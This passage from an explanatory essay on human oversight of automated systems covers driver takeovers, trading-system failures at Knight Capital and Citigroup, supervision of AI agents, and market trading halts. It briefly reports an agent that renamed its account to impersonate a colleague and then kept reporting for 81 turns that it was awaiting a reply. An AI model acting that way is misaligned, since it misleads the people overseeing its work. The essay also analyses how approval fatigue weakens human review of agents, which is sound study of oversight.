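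In several experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Recordings from real roads show that the danger often grows after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars could steer and control their speed while the driver supervised. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the lane or behind another car, and excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

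In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the one ahead if both kept their current speeds. In 78.5 percent of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

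A takeover time that ends when the driver first touches the brake therefore leaves out a dangerous part of the time budget. The drivers didn't necessarily do badly. They still had to press the pedal hard enough, and the car needed time to slow down. Wang and Zhou had also selected cases in which the gap was still shrinking, so some further loss of safety was likely.

In 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the drivers started to act before the system switched off, without waiting for a warning. A person on the loop should do this, and it is encouraging that people did it thousands of times on real roads. However, the recordings come from people who used or logged their drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, and these people may be more attentive than most drivers. A driver who never took over would also not appear in the data.

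### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the system and take over when it can't handle a situation. Those are the hardest moments of the work, and automation has removed the routine tasks through which people used to learn the job.

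Bainbridge argued that operators of automated systems lose skills they don't use, including the ability to recall quickly what they know about how the system behaves. They also lose track of what it is doing at the moment. An operator who takes over suddenly has to find out which way the process is heading, which someone who had been controlling it by hand for an hour would already know. Monitoring the system more closely is not a good solution, because people can't keep their attention for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice on the job.

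The crash of Air France 447 fits the argument well. The autopilot normally flew the plane at high altitude, so pilots rarely did it by hand, and the BEA found that training did not make up for the lack of practice. The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, lost track of the situation after being away for only ten minutes. But one accident can't show how common such failures are, and misleading displays also contributed to this one.

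Bainbridge's argument seems to hold better for the mental part of the job than for the physical part. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks.

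The driving studies support her point about losing touch. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who let the car monitor the road took a third longer to take over than drivers who had to monitor it themselves. The difference is only half a second, but that is an average, and it measures the time to drivers' first action, not whether they understood the situation.

None of this shows that automation makes flying or driving more dangerous overall, since a system can prevent many ordinary mistakes for each difficult takeover it causes. Bainbridge's argument is only about the tasks left to people. It is weakest where a person can take over gradually, or where the automation can stop safely by itself, as is sometimes possible in a refinery but not in a plane at 35,000 feet.

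Practice can restore some of the skills people lose through automation, but the Dutch experiment suggests that more hours of the same exercise may not be enough. Simulators can't reproduce every possible failure, as the BEA points out, so training designers have to choose which principles to practise without knowing what will go wrong.

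## People supervising trading algorithms and AI agents

A person who supervises a trading program is much like a pilot watching an autopilot, except that the program may make more than a thousand trades a second. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two cases in which such programs made enormous trades that nobody wanted. In both cases, people could have stopped the programs sooner.

### Knight Capital: looking for the cause

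Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code for it. The code was for a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg also failed to stop when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never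 retested Power Peg.

As a result, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

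Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

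The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too.

This was mainly a failure of diagnosis. When a system breaks just after an update, it is sensible to try removing the update. Like the co-pilot of Air France 447, the team responded in a way that would have been reasonable for a different problem. But they could have limited the damage by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and said they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

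Without such guidance, 45 minutes could easily pass. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to customers, so someone who thought the fix was two minutes away had a reason to leave it running. Making that same judgment twenty times in a row would have kept it running for 40 minutes. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

People had 89 minutes to respond if the first e-mail counts as a usable sign. If the first usable sign was the growing positions after the market opened, they could have prevented most of the harm but not all of it.

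Knight as a whole doesn't seem to have frozen, because its staff were busy throughout. The SEC's order doesn't describe what each person did minute by minute, so someone with the authority to disconnect the router could still have frozen. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

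Two British regulators investigated. The timeline below comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Time (London) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's own orders hands over to another desk because its staff are on leave |
| 8:54 | The trader starts entering the order |
| 8:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrides those that can be overridden |
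| 8:56 | A second pop-up shows a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK" |
| 8:56:40 to 8:56:46 | The covering desk receives 284 alerts about very large orders |
| 9:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position in another system |
| 9:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 9:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk, which doesn't reply |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time of the cancellation. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

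The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. That morning the price feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked close enough to the 58 million the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The first pop-up would have overloaded anyone who tried to read all of it. Its 711 warnings filled 40 screens and, at two seconds per warning, would have taken about 24 minutes to read. One warning concerned the order's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the value could not be found because market data were missing.

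The trader seems to have responded to the second pop-up out of habit, helped by the reassuring figure they had just seen. Overload is a poor explanation, because this pop-up showed only the number of orders and their total value, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader spent at most about 40 seconds on the two pop-ups, since the first appeared at 8:56 and orders were reaching the trading program by 8:56:40.

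The regulators don't say how often traders saw harmless warnings, so the role of habit is an inference. But the Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could easily click through the pop-ups. It also found that in the 14 months to February 2021, the bank's equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in another system 985 times without the required approval. Some of those changes may have been sensible in the volatile markets of 2020, but traders who changed the limit about 70 times a month were probably not treating it as a reason to stop and think.

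The covering desk received its alerts within six seconds, and the monitoring system showed that they all came from one trader. But the desk's usual job was to look after outside clients, who were asking why the market was falling. Its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out, and didn't at first connect the fall with their own bank. Like the refinery operators at Milford Haven, they were busy dealing with the effects of the problem they were supposed to catch.

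The second monitoring team had too few alerts because its system filtered out 226 of the 234 about suspended orders, which hid most of the order's value. Filtering is a standard remedy for overload, but here it removed the evidence that something extraordinary was happening.

Automatic controls stopped most of the order. Fixed limits blocked $248 billion of it before it left the entry system, and the trading program rejected another $7 billion and suspended $163 billion after sales began. The program was also spreading the sales over the day, so only about 0.3 percent of the original order went through. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013, and the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order without anyone having to notice the error.

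The trader who did notice was partly lucky, having opened the other system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. It then took three and a half minutes to find the error and cancel the order. If the sales went at an even pace, the bank was selling roughly $100 million of shares a minute during that time.

An earlier mistake at Citigroup came more directly from a badly organized queue. In May 2018 a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk worked through rejections one by one, in a system that didn't rank them by size or link related orders. The desk sent part of the purchase order again, but didn't see the rejected sale order until the closing auction had ended. The bank lost $2.7 million.

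### Traders who try not to interfere

People who trade with algorithms often train themselves not to intervene. *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (Borch and Lange, 2017) draws on interviews with high-frequency traders, observations of them at work and how-to books. Supporters of this kind of trading say that algorithms are more rational than people and less likely to make emotional decisions. A trader who overrides a program because she is frightened or attached to it brings back the emotions it was meant to remove. The traders therefore practise techniques to keep their feelings from interfering with the program.

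The discipline of not overriding a program has some merit. The traders who overrode their computer models just before the 1987 crash had to catch up at much worse prices. But leaving a program alone would be expensive if it were broken, as Knight's was. The discipline also makes inaction harder to interpret. If a trader watches her program lose money for ten minutes without touching it, she may be frozen or she may be doing what she trained herself to do.

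Borch and Lange describe an ideal that traders try to live up to, not how often they interfere. *Structured interviews of computer based traders*, published by the British government, describes a practice that sounds almost opposite, in which traders stop the algorithm when the market no longer fits the model or when data arrive late.

The two accounts are compatible if traders avoid overriding individual trades on a feeling but switch the whole program off under conditions they chose beforehand. Late data are an easy condition to define. It is much harder to tell in the moment whether the model no longer fits the market or this is just an ordinary losing day. At Citigroup the price feed was missing, which is the easy kind of condition, but the order system kept running with a price of −1.

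Computer-based traders also rely on contacts at brokers and exchanges to get a sense of the market. Outsiders can sometimes spot a faulty program before its owners do. In May 2021 another Citigroup program sent more than a million orders to an exchange in half an hour because of a defect that had gone unnoticed for four months. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange spotted the problem and told the bank, which cancelled the orders by hand.

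### AI agents that ask for permission

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. Many agents ask their user for permission before certain steps, which puts the user in the loop.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users who repeatedly approve requests so that an agent can continue develop "approval fatigue" and eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They also point out that the user wants the task done but is supposed to check whether each step is safe. Someone who has asked an agent to fix her website wants it fixed, whereas a risk manager at a bank doesn't need a particular trade to go through.

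Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced software developers that suggest how people save effort when supervising AI agents. Developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts are often reasonable, since checking every step could take longer than doing the work by hand, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake. Some developers also felt distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

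How often users approve requests is a poor measure of how well they review them. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and one of them is harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99 percent, and someone who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100 percent. Review time is a little more informative, but only if researchers know what was in the request, since a second is long enough to check a command that lists the files in a folder but far too short to check a change to 400 lines of code. A better test would be to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of them users catch.

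Users can also stop approving steps altogether. Anthropic reported in 2026 that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each step (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being on the loop). This could be carelessness or a sensible use of attention, depending on whether they interrupted at the right moments.

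In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that using AI systems erodes the skills people need to supervise them. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation and is plausible, but the evidence they gather is mixed. It includes early research suggesting that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity, which doesn't show that a programmer misses more errors after a year of working with an agent. They also say that careless approvals could make later agents worse, because developers can use people's responses as training data.

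### Mistakes that start early

To catch a mistake, a supervisor needs some sign of it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied when such signs appeared in 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents worked together. For each run, they identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure, any later signs that something was wrong, and the point where the failure became visible.

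In one example outside the 95, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, then sent the question to someone else. It reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

A person watching that run would have had plenty of time, which seems to be common. The median mistake occurred 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In a run of 33 steps, the mistake would occur at about step 6 and the failure would become visible about 22 steps later. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later.

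In 72 percent of the failed runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. This means that about 63 percent of all failed runs contained a warning that no agent acted on.

A human reviewer might not have caught 63 percent of the failures, because the warnings were somewhere in a long log and are much easier to recognize once you know that the run failed. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions. If most of them do, a reviewer who stopped the agent at every contradiction would mostly raise false alarms.

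The language model Claude annotated the runs, with one instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues compared its results with human labels for 88 of them. The human labels marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and in 37 of these runs Claude had found an earlier mistake. The comparison is a reasonable check, but the two methods were designed to identify slightly different things.

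### Too little time, or too many decisions

Suppose a person needs two minutes to judge a request properly. If the system goes ahead after ten seconds unless she objects, she doesn't have enough time to decide. Hiring ten more people wouldn't help, because each of them would also need two minutes. If the system instead waits for her answer but sends 400 requests a day, she has enough time for any one request but not for all of them, which would take more than 13 hours. Two people could nearly manage that many, and one person could nearly manage half as many.

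At Knight, people had to deal with one problem quickly. Citigroup's covering desk had many alerts to deal with and little time. Someone reviewing a coding agent mostly has to cope with the amount of material, at least when the agent waits for an answer, but can still feel short of time because they want to get on with their work.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. One of his anonymous sources, an intelligence officer, described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

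This is journalism based on anonymous testimony, and the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate, not a measurement. But if the account is accurate, the number of targets doesn't explain why each approval was so quick. Sixty approvals at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a working day. The officer may have had other duties or been under pressure to produce targets quickly. Approval may also have become a formality, and then more time per target would change little unless somebody expected the officer to use it.

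### AI advice in a hurry

Experiments on AI advice can separate the effect of time from these other pressures. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people make predictions with help from an AI model and varied how long they had. More time made people less likely to stick with the model's answer when it was wrong. In a second experiment, they gave people more time when the model was less confident. Together with an explanation of why the time varied, this helped when the model had low confidence and was wrong. Allocating time this way is a good use of limited attention, but it can't help much when an AI system is confident and wrong.

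In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful. People who tended to rely on the AI too much used the assistance differently from those who didn't, so a single design is unlikely to suit everyone.

These results fit the finding by Kocher and colleagues that hurried people are swayed by whatever stands out, since an AI system's recommendation is usually the most prominent thing on the screen. They don't settle how people supervise agents, because the participants were given a question to answer, whereas a supervisor often has to notice that there is a question.

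### Measuring the reviewer's load

If reviewers get too many requests, a system could send fewer when they are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this for submarines in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. In their scenario, a technician who helps to operate the weapons system also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. The technician learns to ignore the display because serious intrusions appear in the same list as notices about outdated printer software, and some alerts cannot be cleared at sea.

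Conklin and colleagues want to estimate how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to anyone. Their proposed rules include these:

| What the submarine records | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| More than 15 other vessels or objects being tracked | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
| Torpedo in the water | High |
| Travelling at periscope depth | High |
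| Travelling deep | Low |
| Training displays in use | Low |

When the load is high, the AI system would handle more of the minor alerts itself. For the rest, it could ask the technician to check one risky step or review its whole chain of reasoning, or pass the case to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate. If a separate estimate showed that the submarine was highly exposed to attack, the system would interrupt the technician more readily, however busy the crew was.

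One danger is that people get used to leaving things to the AI, so Conklin and colleagues would keep a log of everything the system handled alone and regularly make the technician review some cases anyway. Another weakness is that the estimate describes the whole room, so a rested technician and an exhausted one would get the same number of alerts.

Nobody has yet shown that the idea works. Conklin and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and say the rules need testing against real recordings and against how well people review alerts. If the submarine's data don't predict when reviewers make mistakes, most of the benefit disappears.

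According to Vectra AI, a security company, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67 percent of them, and say that 83 percent are false. That leaves about 760 genuine alerts a day, of which teams would miss about 510 if they chose which alerts to skip at random. They surely miss fewer than that, because analysts learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless, but this also makes them more likely to overlook an attacker whose activity triggers those kinds of alert.

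### When there is enough time and the work is dull

People can also supervise badly when they have enough time and few decisions to make. Faas and colleagues studied eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course in Germany, where an AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students about their exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of these conversations a week, with the students' names removed, and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

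The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload tolerable and felt free to do the work in their own way. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and not being able to see whether their feedback made a difference.

Faas and colleagues then made six changes to the interface. Letting tutors filter which conversations to concentrate on made the work more interesting, and letting them share conversations with other tutors created a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, because the course used it to update the assistant only once, which changes to the interface couldn't fix.

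The study included only eight tutors, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It also focused on their experience of the work, so it doesn't show whether more interested tutors catch more mistakes. Still, it is one of the few studies to follow people who supervised an AI system for months as part of their normal job, and a shorter experiment could easily have missed the boredom.

### What carries over from older fields

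Much of what people believe about supervising AI agents comes from research on pilots, nurses and security analysts. For example, Conklin and colleagues cite hospital research which found that between 85 and 99.4 percent of alarms are invalid, and that nurses respond more slowly to real ones as a result. For AI agents, researchers have interviewed developers, followed a few reviewers and analysed failed runs. These studies show that people take shortcuts, but they don't measure what share of an agent's harmful actions a typical reviewer would miss.

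Findings about attention probably apply fairly well to people supervising AI agents, since someone who has seen a thousand harmless alarms has little reason to look closely at the next one, whether it comes from a heart monitor or a coding agent. Findings about takeover times apply less well, because a plane keeps flying while its pilots work out what is wrong, but an agent that edits code can usually pause for an hour without harm. Agents that send payments or delete records are more like planes, because pausing them doesn't undo what they have already done.

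Stopping an agent also doesn't repair its work. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Knight's staff had the same problem when they restored an earlier version of their software, because that version contained the fault.

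## Designing oversight around human response times

Anyone who relies on human intervention assumes that there will be enough time for each decision and enough people to make them all. Designers can test both assumptions with simple arithmetic before a system goes into use.

The time condition is:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

The workload condition is:

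decisions per hour × minutes per decision ≤ reviewers × minutes each can spend reviewing per hour

### The time condition on May 6, 2010

Suppose a risk manager at the mutual fund company was watching its sell program during the Flash Crash and could switch it off. She needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 120 to understand it, 30 to decide and 10 to act, 170 in total. These figures are illustrative, though the pilots in the Dutch experiment took about two minutes to identify a drifting speed display. If she has rehearsed a rule such as "switch it off when the alarm sounds", she might need only 12 seconds. She has until 2:45:28 p.m., when the exchange paused trading.

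| First usable sign | Time budget | Left over after 170 seconds | Left over after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program starts (2:32) | About 808 seconds | 638 seconds | 796 seconds |
| The fast fall begins (2:41:00) | 268 seconds | 98 seconds | 256 seconds |
| The steepest fall begins (2:45:13) | 15 seconds | 155 seconds too late | 3 seconds |
| The half-second drop before the pause | 0.5 seconds | 169.5 seconds too late | 11.5 seconds too late |

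If she starts at 2:41, she technically meets the condition, but she does not switch the program off until 2:43:50. If prices fell at an even pace, they would already be down about 2 percent by then. Other people were selling too, so switching it off might not have prevented the rest of the fall.

Understanding the problem takes 120 of her 170 seconds, so a rule that lets her act without understanding it saves the most time. An earlier sign also helps. Anyone who knew at 2:32 that the program would sell at any price already had a reason to watch it closely. No training can make a person fast enough for the last row, where only an automatic control would work.

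Staff at the trading firms whose programs had paused automatically faced a much easier problem, because they had minutes rather than seconds to decide when to restart.

### The workload condition

Suppose a company's AI agents send 30 requests an hour for approval, and a proper review takes four minutes. That makes 120 minutes of work every hour. Two reviewers could manage it only if they never took a break and the requests arrived evenly. If each reviewer can work for 45 minutes an hour, the company needs three (120 / 45 ≈ 2.7).

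On a bad day the requests might triple to 90 an hour, which is 360 minutes of work and would take eight reviewers. The three reviewers have 135 minutes between them, so they would have to either spend only a minute and a half on each request or let the queue grow. The company should plan for the bad day, because that is probably when the reviews matter most.

The minutes needed per decision are the hardest number to find, because reviewers under pressure will adapt to whatever time they have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when an agent's work gets more complicated. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measurement instead of the review.

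### What each design can fix

The designs below address different kinds of inaction.

| Design | Inaction it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause, with a person deciding when to restart | Overload, and paralysis due to lack of time | People may rush to act before the pause |
| Limits fixed in advance | Defensive freezing and paralysis, because nobody has to act | Limits go out of date |
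| Stop control that needs no diagnosis | Paralysis | Stopping can do harm |
| Safe default when nobody answers | Freezing, paralysis and being unable to act | One default rarely suits every situation |
| Fewer and ranked alerts | Overload | The filter may hide the alert that matters |
| Rehearsed responses | Paralysis | The next emergency may look different |
| Review after the fact | Overload | Some actions only seem reversible |

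None of these measures does much about deliberate withdrawal, which calls for changing people's incentives to stay. During the Flash Crash, firms worried about which trades the exchanges would cancel, and the SEC later worked with the exchanges on more objective rules, according to the official summary in MarketWatch. Firms have one less reason to withdraw if they know which trades will stand.

### How trading halts work

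Trading halts are the best-studied of these designs because exchanges have used them for decades and keep detailed records. In the US, a computer checks the value of the S&P 500 every second from 9:30 a.m. When the index has fallen 7 percent, the exchanges halt trading across the market, in more than 9,000 securities, for 15 minutes. Traders can enter or cancel orders on many exchanges during that time, and auctions then set the reopening prices.

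During the first 15 seconds, the single-stock rule only blocks trades outside the price band, which can be enough if a stock has briefly run out of buyers. The five-minute pause that may follow gives people time to work out whether the stock's value has really changed.

### Do people use the time to think?

The first market-wide halt, on October 27, 1997, gives little support to the idea that people use the time to reconsider. SEC staff interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokers and three most active mutual fund groups for *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). A few firms used the 30 minutes to check their orders and systems, but the vast majority had their traders wait. Traders at a few firms thought the halt had made people more worried.

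This was a weak test, though. The halt came after a fall of only 4.54 percent, while trading was still orderly, so there were few overloaded people for a pause to help.

A pause should help more if people learn something during it. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* compared stocks halted because of news. Volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level when stocks reopened after five minutes of quotes, but rose much less when they reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quotes. This fits the theory that waiting helps when an answer is coming, although traders in the second group also had a whole night to read the news.

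The Chicago futures exchange now reopens share index futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares reopen, so that people can see what others will pay before they trade shares.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide halt came into force four times in ten days. The exchanges reviewed it in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021):

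| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings became smaller after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and extreme volatility often subsides without a halt.

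Independent comparisons are less clear. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts raised volatility and trading costs just after trading resumed, but also brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which the exchanges' industry group published, reported lower trading costs and less selling pressure after the halts.

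Pauses in single stocks are much more common, which makes them easier to study, but the results conflict:

- Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders find a new price during the break but made the market more volatile and less liquid afterwards.
- Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, studied a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments in the European Union. Volatility was lower after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.
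- Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found lower volatility and narrower gaps after pauses in Tokyo.

The Tokyo study separates the effect of the pause from that of the price move particularly well because the exchange sets its thresholds in yen, not percentages. If a move of 30 yen triggers a pause, for example, a 500-yen stock pauses after a 6 percent move and a 600-yen stock after a 5 percent move. Kasahara and Yamada could therefore compare stocks that had similar percentage moves but differed in how close they were to a pause. The study's results may not carry over to exchanges with different rules.

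All of these studies measure prices and orders, so they can't show whether anyone thought more clearly. A pause could help because frightened people calm down, because programs reset, or because new buyers have time to arrive.

### The rush before a halt

The main objection to halts is that people may rush to sell before one starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

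*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an approaching trading halt can push prices down even if nobody panics. Investors who own shares can't sell them during a halt, however bad the news gets. As a halt comes closer, fewer investors want to be holding shares when it starts. The price has to fall to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer still.

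Their evidence comes from E-mini trades between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. These results fit the model, but a market that has dropped 6 percent would probably be volatile even if no halt were possible. There is also little data near the threshold. From the introduction of the single-stock price bands until the MWCB Working Group reported, the S&P 500 fell as much as 6 percent on only five days, all of them in March 2020. A useful comparison would be steep falls after 3:25 p.m., when a 7 percent drop no longer stops trading.

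The events of 1997 offer some evidence that traders rush to sell before an expected halt. When the exchanges reopened at 3:06 p.m., everyone knew that a second halt would end trading for the day. Shares then fell at about 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent before the first halt and 0.01 percent that morning. The market hit the second threshold after 24 minutes. Almost all the firms the SEC interviewed said that the threshold had pulled prices down.

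But the decline did not speed up steadily as the market neared the threshold, and it slowed just before reaching it. Earlier that afternoon, the market had come within seven points of the first threshold and then risen by about 70 points. SEC staff concluded that the second halt may have had a magnet effect, but that a single event couldn't prove it.

Several firms that traded with quantitative programs said they hadn't sold faster as the halts approached. Their models did not account for halts, and staff could not add them that afternoon. So any rush probably came mostly from people deciding to sell early.

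Researchers also disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred in March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. The MWCB Working Group replied that prices kept falling after the halts, which suggested that the 7 percent threshold hadn't drawn prices towards it. That argument isn't very strong, because the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices reach the threshold, not whether they stop there. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so there was hardly any time for a rush to sell.

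*Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade. This is only partly reassuring, since a market can also fall because buyers hold back. In 1997, some investors who had been buying earlier in the day stopped as the first halt approached.

### Four days in China

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index rose or fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. On the first day, the index fell 5 percent soon after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the index reached the second threshold in about two minutes, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Three days later, the market closed for the day after half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

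It told reporters that the rule wasn't the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. Investors had other reasons to sell that week. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to end, and some observers blamed a weak economic survey.

The thresholds were also low for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, says they would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. A rule that stops trading so often will interrupt many people who have good reasons to trade.

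Academic studies of the Chinese halts don't agree either. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the move to new prices and added to volatility, while other researchers found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) covers stocks that rose to their daily price ceiling during the collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's magnet effect was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of a market-wide halt, but only a few stocks hit their ceilings.

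Under both China's rule and the American rule of 1997, a further fall of less than three percentage points after the first halt would end trading for the day. In March 2020, the next halt was six points further down and would have lasted only 15 minutes. If the model by Chen and colleagues is right, the rush should be strongest when the next halt is close and long, and all three cases fit that prediction. This suggests leaving a wide gap between thresholds and avoiding halts that last the rest of the day.

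Another option is a different trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which a halt triggered by volatility, instead of a price level, has weaker side effects. Chen told MIT Sloan that regulators should look for more direct signs that a market isn't working, and that there were no obvious ones before the halts of March 2020. Such a trigger is harder for traders to anticipate, which would reduce the rush but also make planning harder.

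Regulators have accepted the exchanges' view so far. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the American market-wide rule permanent.

### When everyone pauses at once

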